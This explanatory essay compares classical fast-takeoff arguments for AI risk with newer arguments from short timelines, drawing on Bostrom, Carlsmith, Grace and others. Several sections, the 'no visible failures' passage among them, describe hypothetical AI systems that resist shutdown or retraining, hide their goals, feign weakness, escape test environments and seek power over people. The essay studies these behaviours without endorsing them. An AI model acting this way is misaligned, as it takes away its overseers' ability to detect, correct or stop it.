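# Short timelines instead of fast takeoff in machine learning scientists' arguments for AI risk

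## The classical argument, and the difference between an arrival date and a takeoff speed

Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether machines more intelligent than people would endanger humanity. Much of the dispute is about the length of two periods. The first runs from today to human-level artificial intelligence (AI), which can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Its length is the *timeline*, and it ends on the *arrival date*. The second runs from human-level AI to *superintelligence*, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This second period is the *takeoff*, and the shorter it is, the faster the takeoff.

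The people who first worked out the case for catastrophe, chiefly the mathematician I. J. Good, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, saw the danger in a takeoff too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning (the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI systems), became alarmed around 2023, mainly because they had come to think the arrival date was much nearer than they had believed. Either claim can be true while the other is false, but they are easy to confuse because both can be put as "there isn't enough time".

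### From Good to Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the runaway process he expected an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later literature on AI risk is about that condition, which Good mentioned in half a sentence.

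Yudkowsky took up the idea in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and, in the same year, in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the two positions. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each invention makes others possible, and there is no single moment when industrialisation happens. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers were building human-like AI, more computing power and the AI systems' own contributions would bring it to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

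Yudkowsky's main reason was the loop that Good had described. While humans do the research, the intelligence that makes the improvements stays roughly constant. Once AI systems do it, each improvement also raises their ability to find the next one. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at an improbably exact rate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which starts from Good's paragraph, gives a numerical example. Human engineers took about eighteen months to double the density of transistors on a chip. Minds running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so if the doubling took them the same amount of thought, they would finish in 47 seconds. That figure isn't realistic, since such minds would have to wait for factories and experiments, but the example makes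 it hard to assume that progress would continue at the same rate once AI systems replaced human researchers.

Bostrom (2014) combined these ideas into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence*. Humans dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A machine with the same kind of advantage over humans could become very powerful. If its goals were hostile, it would stop people from replacing it or changing those goals, so they would have only one chance to build it correctly. Bostrom also argued that progress would not pause at the human level, comparing AI to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station.

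Bostrom also sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models produced most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed, checked and revised their work. A feedback loop in AI research would produce a moderate or fast takeoff on this scale.

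Stripped down, the classical argument runs roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later, somebody builds human-level AI.
2. Superintelligence follows within days, or at most within a few years.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals can prevent anyone from switching it off or changing it.
4. Giving an AI system the right goals is hard, and nobody yet knows how to do it.

It follows that people must solve the problem of goals before the takeoff begins, because they will have no second attempt.

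### A premise about speed and none about the date

The words "sooner or later" in that outline are deliberate. In his preface, Bostrom writes that "it is no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict precisely when one will come. He thinks one is somewhat likely this century, and most of the book is about what happens after that.

Bostrom had good reason to leave dates out of his argument, because an argument that depended on them would have lost credibility each time a forecast failed. Forecasters in the 1940s often placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead, and Bostrom observes that the expected date had been receding ever since at a rate of one year per year. He suggests that the figure stays at about twenty because it is convenient for forecasters. A technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably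 already exists as a laboratory prototype, so a shorter forecast is easy to check. Twenty years allows time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, and the forecaster's career may be nearly over by then.

Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't undermine his argument about the intelligence explosion, which is conditional: if a machine surpasses people at designing machines, then an explosion follows. A two-day takeoff would leave as little room for correction in 2200 as in 2030.

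Within the classical argument, the arrival date determines how long people have to solve the problem of goals before the takeoff. It matters a good deal whether they have five years or a hundred, because this affects their chance of success and how soon they should start. But the deadline exists because of the speed of the takeoff and what a superintelligence could do afterwards.

Bostrom warned about AI without predicting that it would arrive soon. Decades earlier, the founders of AI research believed that human-level AI was close, but for the most part they saw no danger in it. Bostrom finds this astonishing, and suggests that imagining a machine as intelligent as a person had exhausted their capacity for speculation, so they never asked what such a machine would become next. This shows only what the founders believed, and they may have overlooked something, but it suggests that a near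 arrival date alarms people only when they also hold a belief about what the arrival will set off.

### What the word "takeoff" covers

"Fast takeoff" has become a loose label for several claims that need not all be true together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He describes takeoff in general as the transition from some level of AI capability beyond today's to a much higher and riskier one, and distinguishes five variants.

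- A **fast** takeoff takes little time.
- A **discontinuous** takeoff goes much faster than an extrapolation of the earlier trend would have predicted.
- A **concentrated** takeoff leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. The actor may be an AI system.
- An **intelligence explosion** is explosive growth in the most advanced AI capabilities, at least for a while, because AI is helping to improve AI.
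- **Recursive self-improvement** means that one particular AI system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again, and so on.

A takeoff can be fast without having any of the other properties. Carlsmith's example of speed without feedback is what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, in which the world already has far more computing power than its AI programs can exploit. A better program could then use all of it at once, and capability would climb steeply even though no AI system had helped to design anything.

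*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a toy example of a fast but continuous takeoff, in which the effective IQ of AI systems starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, while in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The growth rate is the same in both years, and someone who had plotted the right quantity from the start could have drawn the curve in advance. There is no agreed unit for that quantity, which is one reason the argument about discontinuities has been so hard to settle. If five companies all triple the ability of their systems every year, the takeoff is fast, continuous and spread across developers.

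A takeoff can also be discontinuous without being fast, at least on Carlsmith's definition of discontinuity. If the earlier trend pointed to another century of work and the work took twenty years, that would be a large break from the trend but still a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity. He compares it to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version in use the year before, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist, replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. But according to the same essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so the two camps are closer than the titles of their debates suggest.

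Much of the older debate was about concentration, meaning whether a single project would pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word *foom* for an intelligence explosion inside one small project that outgrows the rest of the world. Such a project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else. Hanson rejected that picture, but he still thought growth could become much faster. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. That would be a very fast takeoff by most standards, but it wouldn't require any single firm to be ahead of all the others.

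An intelligence explosion also does not require any one system to rewrite itself. Thousands of AI systems in a dozen companies could each speed up AI research a little and together produce the same feedback loop. This loop need not lead to an explosion. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, the gains shrink and the process peters out. Carlsmith insists that anyone who predicts an explosion must explain why this would not happen.

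Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five, and his own argument for existential risk assumes none of them. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. These estimates rest on one person's rough judgements about six premises, so they are weak evidence of the size of the risk. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, but he says the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. His case for catastrophe therefore does not depend on a fast takeoff or, in its essentials, on a near arrival date.

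The labels are also confusing, because different authors use "slow" and "soft" to mean very different things. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) uses the older terms "hard" and "soft". Christiano measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy.

| Author | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Slow | Decades to centuries from human level to superintelligence |
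| Bostrom | Moderate | Months to years |
| Bostrom | Fast | Minutes to days |
| Sarma | Soft | Much more gradual than hard, perhaps many months or years |
| Sarma | Hard | Minutes, hours or days |
| Christiano | Slow | World output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year. So in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today, and then accelerates further. Bostrom would probably call this takeoff moderate. Whether a researcher's belief in "slow takeoff" is reassuring therefore depends on which scale the researcher has in mind.

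### Any date can go with any speed

People can combine the same view of when human-level AI will arrive with different views of how fast takeoff will be. In 2014, Bostrom left the arrival date open but thought takeoff might be very fast. Sarma and colleagues describe other combinations. They think that even *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which human-level AI arrives within a few years, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching human level soon does not imply a jump afterwards. Some forecasters hold that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates AI research from superintelligence, since hardware, data or a lack of new ideas would slow progress. Someone who holds that view could still expect AI research to be fully automated next year.

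Arrival date and takeoff speed are logically independent but causally linked. On Christiano's gradual path, AI systems speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and much of that help comes before AI reaches human level. On the rival picture, AI contributes little to its own improvement until some threshold and then contributes enormously. If the underlying research problems are equally hard in both cases, the earlier help on the gradual path brings the arrival date forward, so a smoother takeoff goes with a *shorter* timeline. If someone's timeline has shrunk because AI tools are already useful in the laboratory, that usefulness is, if anything, some evidence against an abrupt takeoff.

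### When does the clock start?

Human-level AI is a poor starting point for measuring a takeoff because authors define it differently. Sarma and colleagues list, among others, systems that can do most economically valuable work, systems that can practise most professions as well as a typical human, and systems that match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition moves the dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 but put the similar-sounding "full automation of labor" at 2116, 69 years later.

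Real AI systems complicate the problem further because their abilities are uneven. Researchers call this a "jagged" frontier, a phrase from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used the language model GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but distinctly worse work on tasks outside it. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems in 2025 on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, GPT-5 reached 57 per cent of the level of a well-educated adult, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. Later models have improved on these results, but an overall score can rise for years while one low component keeps a system short of "human level".

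The same history can count as a moderate or a fast takeoff, depending on when the takeoff is said to begin. Suppose AI overtakes the best human scientists at AI research three years from now, and five years later it can do most professional work. One weakness, such as poor long-term memory, persists for another five years, and within days of overcoming it the AI is superhuman at everything. The takeoff lasted ten years if it began when AI overtook scientists at AI research, five years if it began when AI could do most professional work, and a few days if it began when AI equaled people in every respect.

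The strictest starting line in fact makes a fast takeoff almost automatic. A system that has only just caught up with people in its weakest subject is already far ahead of them in most others, so very little remains to be done. A takeoff that is fast in this sense has little of the force of the classical argument, since people would have lived with partly superhuman machines for a decade and had every opportunity to learn from them. (They would also have spent that decade exposed to whatever those machines could do.)

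A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Write *H* for the date of human-level AI and *S* for the date of superintelligence. Then

timeline = *H* − today

takeoff length = *S* − *H*

and the sum of the two is *S* − today, in which *H* no longer appears. Moving the definition of human level so that *H* comes four years earlier takes four years off the timeline and adds four years to the takeoff, while the world stays exactly as it was. Two forecasters who expect the same events in the same order can thus appear to disagree, one warning of short timelines and the other of a fast takeoff. Any claim that an argument has moved from speed to dates should first pass this test: has the expected course of events changed, or only the place where somebody drew the line?

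One solution is to tie the starting point to the capabilities that create the danger, as Carlsmith roughly does. His argument concerns systems that can plan, that understand what they would gain from having power over people, and that outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks which confer power, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems may be very bad at everything else. The starting point is then when AI systems become able to do serious and lasting damage, or when they begin to speed up AI research substantially, even if they cannot yet match a person in every field. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may well come before human-level AI under any of its definitions.

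### A takeoff that nobody outside can see

Takeoff speed is the rate at which the intelligence of AI systems changes, which is separate from how much visible upheaval they cause. Sarma wrote his 2017 note largely to make this distinction, because the word "explosion" suggests something that bystanders would notice. He also claimed that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because a superintelligence would act with more care and insight than its weaker predecessors. His definition is sound regardless, but this claim holds only under his assumption that the designers had already given the superintelligence the right goals, which proponents of the classical argument doubt.

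Visible change depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from the laboratory into use across the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Firms then build it into products and ways of working. Measurable changes in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states begin only after that. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around it. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

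When takeoff is fast but diffusion is slow, Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in eight months and releases nothing. By Bostrom's measure, this is a moderate takeoff, nearly a fast one. By Christiano's, takeoff has barely begun, because the company has added almost nothing to world output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts two reasons Yudkowsky gave Christiano why progress inside laboratories might not show up in economic statistics. The first is regulation. Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because selling the cars requires government approval and destroying the world does not. The second is deception. Suppose an AI system has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and would need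 800 to build a weapon against humanity. Its best strategy is to appear weaker than it is for a year. Outsiders would see a year of ordinary or even disappointing progress and then a catastrophe, although the system's capability had grown smoothly throughout.

The deception case assumes a great deal, including a system that already has hostile goals and can estimate how far it has to go. Secrecy can arise without those assumptions, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their best systems to themselves for a time. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that the most informative evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research was proprietary to the laboratories. A takeoff can therefore seem faster to outsiders than to people inside the companies. If it lasts two years and news of it gets out after twenty months, governments and the public have four months to respond.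 Outsiders who learn late that human-level AI has arrived also lose preparation time, because part of the period in which they believed they were still preparing came after the arrival.

### Can a date stand in for a speed?

A fast takeoff and a near arrival date both reduce *preparation time*, the time available for technical safety work and for building institutions before AI can no longer be corrected. A fast takeoff removes time after human-level AI arrives, while a near arrival date removes time before it. This is why the newer warnings can sound like the old argument with a different number.

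Imagine two futures, however. In the first, human-level AI is fifty years away, and superintelligence follows it in two days. People have half a century to think but no opportunity to learn from the systems they are worried about. In the second, human-level AI is three years away, and superintelligence takes another twenty. People have almost no time to prepare, but they then have two decades to study such systems, make mistakes with them and perhaps repair the damage. The classical argument was made for the first future, and its premise about speed supports the conclusion in several ways, only one of which is that people would be short of time. Hinton, Bengio and others who reason as they do are mostly worried about something closer to the second future. Does the conclusion still follow if a premise about the date replaces the premise about speed?

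## What fast takeoff does in the classical argument

The classical premise that superintelligence follows human-level AI within days, or at most a few years, supports five conclusions. People would have little time to react. They could not learn by trial and error, and no visible failure would warn them beforehand. One system would outmatch all others. People outside AI research would have a reason to act long before the danger existed. Anyone who replaces this premise with short timelines must either support these conclusions in another way or show that the argument works without them.

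Tom Adamczewski examined three of them while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), he traced the lack of trial and error, the absence of warning and the dominance of one system to Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would emerge through a discontinuous jump in an AI system's capabilities. Such a jump matters because it skips the intermediate systems. Some of the effects that Adamczewski attributes to the jump can also result from speed alone, or from one project's lead over the rest.

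| Function | What it requires of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Little time to react | It is faster than people can respond |
| No trial and error | It skips the intermediate systems, or passes through them too fast for anyone to learn from them |
| No visible failures beforehand | AI systems become good at hiding bad goals as soon as they have a motive to hide them |
| One system outmatching all others | One project is far ahead, and speed widens any lead it has |
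| A reason for outsiders to act early | It is shorter than the time that safety work takes |

### Little time to react

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set out the argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) that advanced AI may produce very rapid change, which would weaken people's control over events because they need time to make choices that are better than random. On this argument, if change were fast enough, people would play no meaningful part in what happens, and a future that nobody steers is likely to be bad for them. AI Impacts compares this to driving. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes are useless to a driver who has no time to press the pedal.

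The inference depends only on the takeoff's speed. It works equally well if the takeoff follows a trend that everybody predicted, or if ten companies go through it at the same time. How fast the takeoff must be depends on the response. Carlsmith notes that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. A company might withdraw a model within a day, but a treaty takes years to negotiate, so an eight-month takeoff would leave time only for the withdrawal.

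AI can also act too fast for people to react during a slow takeoff. *The Problem*, a recent restatement of the classical case, points out that current systems already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human. AI Impacts distinguishes the speed at which AI systems act from the speed at which developers produce new ones. Even if superintelligence were thirty years away, an AI system could break into a network in minutes, before anyone had time to react, but people would then have years to respond to the break-in.

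AI Impacts challenges the whole inference by pointing out that AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. How reassuring this is depends on whether the defending systems can be trusted, which proponents of the classical argument doubt.

### No trial and error

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and repairing it. They can do this only if they survive the failures and have time to learn from them. In the classical argument, the first system that shows whether people have solved the problem of goals is also the first that can stop them from correcting a mistake.

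A jump in capability would have this effect because there would be no weaker systems to practise on. But a smooth takeoff could have it too. In two days, AI might pass through every intermediate level, and some of the systems on the way might fail in instructive ways, but nobody could work out what had gone wrong before the next one arrived. Write *W* for the time during which AI is capable enough for its failures to be instructive and still too weak to prevent repairs. Write *c* for the time it takes to notice a failure, understand it and repair it. Developers then get roughly

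number of attempts = *W* / *c*

If a repair takes six months, a window of twenty years allows forty attempts, a window of one year allows two, and a window of two days allows none. A jump sets *W* to zero directly. Concentration matters little here, because ten projects that each pass through the window in two days would learn hardly more than one would.

Forty attempts may still be too few, because what developers learn from a weak system helps only if it also holds for a stronger one. Carlsmith warns that a technique that stops deception in a rudimentary system may fail on a system much cleverer than its designers.

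### No visible failures beforehand

Bostrom warns of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against its operators once it is strong enough. If a system has goals its operators would dislike, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off on discovering them, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals.

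None of these steps includes a claim about the speed of the takeoff. Speed and discontinuity matter only for explaining why earlier, clumsier systems did not try the same thing and get caught. According to one reader's summary of Adamczewski's analysis, gradual progress would presumably produce AI systems that try to hide their goals and fail. A discontinuity would explain why no such systems appeared first.

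Carlsmith agrees that rudimentary deception would probably come first, and compares it to children's lies, which adults easily spot. But he also thinks this clumsy stage could be very short or absent, even if AI improved gradually. A system may need much the same understanding to recognize the advantages of power as to recognize the consequences of getting caught. If so, it would become motivated to seek power and cautious about getting caught at almost the same time. The treacherous turn would then require a jump in the narrow skill of concealment, but not in general capability.

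Carlsmith describes AI agents with long-term goals that behave well for years after deployment because seizing power is not yet worth the risk, then try to seize it when some other disruption has weakened society. Such an attempt could surprise everyone even at the end of a takeoff lasting decades.

### One system outmatching all others

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's book as a list of premises, and the decisive strategic advantage is one of the main ones. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Bostrom's major argument for it is that a takeoff lasting only days or hours would leave existing institutions and technologies no time to hold the system back.

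Strictly speaking, this function needs concentration, and speed is one way of getting it. Suppose all projects follow the same curve, on which capability doubles every *d* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead. Then

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*d*)

A project with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. Capability has no agreed unit, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate Carlsmith's point that in a faster takeoff, a smaller lead in calendar time may give a larger absolute advantage. The calculation assumes that followers cannot catch up by copying. If two projects are equally capable, the ratio between them stays at one regardless of how fast they both improve.

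Even a large lead over other AI systems might not be a large lead over humanity. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, so an AI system slightly cleverer than any individual is still far weaker than a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. Grace thinks the total amount of thinking AI systems do matters, and that they probably can't take over the world if together they amount to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably can if they amount to a million human civilisations. Her objection is therefore strong against a single system just above human level, but much weaker against a large population of such systems or a single system already far above human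 level.

The conclusion may not need a single dominant system. Adamczewski describes a newer argument, which he attributes to Christiano and Grace, that drops the jump in capability. In this argument, human values gradually lose their influence over the future if people spread advanced AI across the economy before they have worked out how to give it the right goals. AI has to be more capable than people for this to happen, but no one system has to be more capable than the others. Carlsmith makes the same point using chimpanzees, which have no power in the world even though no single human or institution rules it. The argument works if most of the leading systems have bad goals. If only one developer's system does, the others could help contain it, so it matters again whether that system is far ahead.

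### A reason for outsiders to act early

This function concerns what people should do about a catastrophe and when, whereas the other four concern how likely one is. If safety work takes ten years and the takeoff takes fifty, people can wait to begin until human-level AI exists, when they will have real systems to study. If the takeoff takes six years, they have to begin at least four years before human-level AI arrives, and nobody can be sure when it will arrive.

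*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* illustrates this with a hypothetical timeline. Computers match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the "village idiot" in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. People therefore have one year between the average human and Einstein, compared with fifty in the essay's slower scenario, and superintelligence arrives six years after computers match the average human.

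Writers used this inference to answer the complaint that it was too early to worry about superintelligence, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction for newcomers, concedes that no AI of the time could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. It replies that leading AI scientists in a survey expected human-level AI, on average, as early as 2040, and that progress might suddenly accelerate around then. The 2040 date makes the matter relevant to people now alive, who should not wait for clearer signs because progress could accelerate so suddenly. Hanson, who expected neither a jump nor a single winner, recommended waiting.

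A fast takeoff doesn't have to be probable to serve this purpose. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary had the impression that many people who cite a discontinuity think it less than 50 per cent likely, perhaps very unlikely, but prepare for it because the stakes are so high. No survey backs this impression, but the reasoning is the same as for buying insurance.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that people cannot always get around the deadline by leaving preparation to early AI systems, even though those systems would work quickly during the takeoff itself. An intelligence explosion would bring problems such as new weapons of mass destruction and opportunities for AI-enabled autocracy, and the paper argues that people should begin work on some of them now.

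### Would gradual progress give the problem away?

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classical arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). His central objection to the case for alarm under gradual progress, which Carlsmith quotes, is that if bad goals are a real problem, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and they would have enough warning to work on solutions.

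Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects *warning shots*, in which weak systems lie, break out of test environments or gain unauthorised access to resources, and he thinks they would be valuable evidence, the earlier the better. But he doubts they would be enough, because recognising a problem does not solve it and some apparent solutions would only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also get caught less often because they can predict which misbehaviour their operators would notice. Warning shots could therefore become rarer while the fault remained, and developers might conclude that the early failures had come from a lack of intelligence.

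Garfinkel's expectation that people would stop is the most doubtful. A reader who reviewed Adamczewski's summary thought that early misalignment (goals that differ from what the designers intended) might be obvious to everyone but still hard to fix. People might also keep using such a system because it was "aligned enough" to be helpful at its current level of ability. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political disagreement, with some countries banning the research and others accelerating it in the hope that smarter systems would help. That commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but increasingly unsure about faster ones.

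Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. Other cases support Garfinkel: accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans. Gradual progress gives people opportunities to correct mistakes, which they would never have according to the classical argument. A theory of machine intelligence cannot settle whether people would use those opportunities, because that depends on governments and companies.

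### Carlsmith's route to catastrophe

Carlsmith's own argument shows what the case looks like when nothing in it depends on a fast takeoff. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the value of power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer it.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
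3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but look attractive anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

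A fast takeoff would have made the fifth premise easy to defend, because people could not correct a system that became superintelligent overnight. Carlsmith instead has to explain how correction could fail gradually. He begins with usefulness, imagining a population of highly intelligent chimpanzees who will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gives them the right incentives, but who would seize power given the chance. During a pandemic, somebody would ask them for a vaccine even if everybody knew the risk. People who declined to use the chimpanzees would fall behind their business and military competitors, and the chimpanzees would gain influence with each task.

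Careful developers are also at a disadvantage if a safe system is more expensive or less capable than a risky one, unless they can persuade everyone else to be equally careful. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse. Some failures would also go unnoticed, because a patient system could conceal its goals after deployment just as it had during testing. Together, these problems could let harmful behaviour spread and worsen in public view.

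Carlsmith says that correction might well succeed, through recalls, regulation and international agreements after the first serious incidents. He does not think failure is certain, or even the most likely outcome. A rapid takeoff would make failure more likely, because it would cause more general upheaval and leave less time to gain experience. It therefore makes his fifth premise more likely, but the premise could be true without it.

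### Grace's doubts about speed

Grace also divides the last step of the argument into two routes, though she has doubts about both. AI could destroy humanity quickly, or it could gradually gain control of the future by accumulating resources. Either route would be enough for the argument, so refuting fast takeoff would leave the second one open.

For the quick route, she thinks people often point to a feedback loop without showing that it runs fast. Technology already helps to improve technology, and no explosion has followed in minutes. Bostrom's own equation, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces in a discussion of his chapter on takeoff, can illustrate her objection:

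rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort put into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make progress with that effort. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, so optimisation power is a constant *k* times the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance stays fixed at *R*. Intelligence then grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × *R*/*k*. If *R*/*k* is one day, it doubles in about 17 hours, and if *R*/*k* is ten years, it doubles in about seven years. The feedback loop is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring *k* and *R*. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth isn't exponential.

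A second argument for fast takeoff is that a small difference between the brains of humans and other apes produced an enormous difference in achievement. Grace replies that some of the difference may lie in abilities that help humans communicate, which would not matter in the same way for AI. Even if one powerful mental innovation did separate humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not find it at the same stage.

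Grace's doubts about the gradual route are less familiar. AI systems may do a great deal of valuable work without gaining any power from it, because their owners collect the proceeds. She also applies the whole argument to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and accumulate resources far beyond any individual's. Most people nevertheless regard corporations as a manageable problem. Grace's point is that the argument must include as premises any differences meant to explain this, such as that corporations consist of humans, or that they are less intelligent or less consistent in their aims than a superintelligence would be. The comparison with corporations has more force against a gradual takeover than a sudden one, since no corporation has ever become a thousand times more capable in a week. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern,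 though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What the year 2070 does

Carlsmith puts "by 2070" in front of all six premises. The argument is just as valid without the phrase. If people ever build such systems and the other premises hold, catastrophe follows. The list of premises in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also gives Bostrom's argument a rough timeframe, "the foreseeable future (decades to centuries)", which is so broad that it excludes little except the possibility that the event never happens.

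The date does matter for putting a number on the risk. Write *p* for the probability that somebody can build the dangerous systems by a given year, and *q* for the combined probability of the other five premises if they can. The probability of catastrophe by that year is

risk = *p* × *q*

With invented figures of 50 per cent for *p* and 10 per cent for *q*, the risk is 5 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent for a later year and *q* is unchanged, the risk by that year is 9 per cent. If no year is specified, *p* is the probability that people will ever be able to build such systems, and the result is the total risk, with no indication of when it would occur.

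An estimate with a deadline also depends on the speed of takeoff, because the catastrophe has to happen before the deadline. If dangerous systems appear in 2065 and take twenty years to displace humanity, the fifth premise does not come true by 2070, although the outcome is just as bad. So *q* is lower when the deadline falls soon after the systems arrive, and a slow takeoff can reduce Carlsmith's figure merely by moving the catastrophe past 2070.

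Leaving that effect aside, an earlier arrival date changes only *p* if *q* stays the same, so the danger comes sooner and its eventual size is unchanged. But *q* includes the probability that people fail to give AI the right goals and then fail to correct it, and both failures may depend on how long people have had to prepare. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much today's systems can reveal about future risks. If people would be less prepared for human-level AI in five years than in fifty, *q* is higher for the earlier date, and a short timeline makes catastrophe more likely as well as sooner.

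## How Hinton, Bengio and others came to argue from arrival dates

For most of the 2010s, many AI researchers answered warnings like Bostrom's by saying that human-level AI was too far away to worry about yet. A researcher could say this and still accept every step of Bostrom's argument, in which he made no claim about dates. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both concluded that human-level AI might be close, and began to warn the public about it. Their earlier statements help show which of their beliefs had changed by then.

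### Overpopulation on Mars

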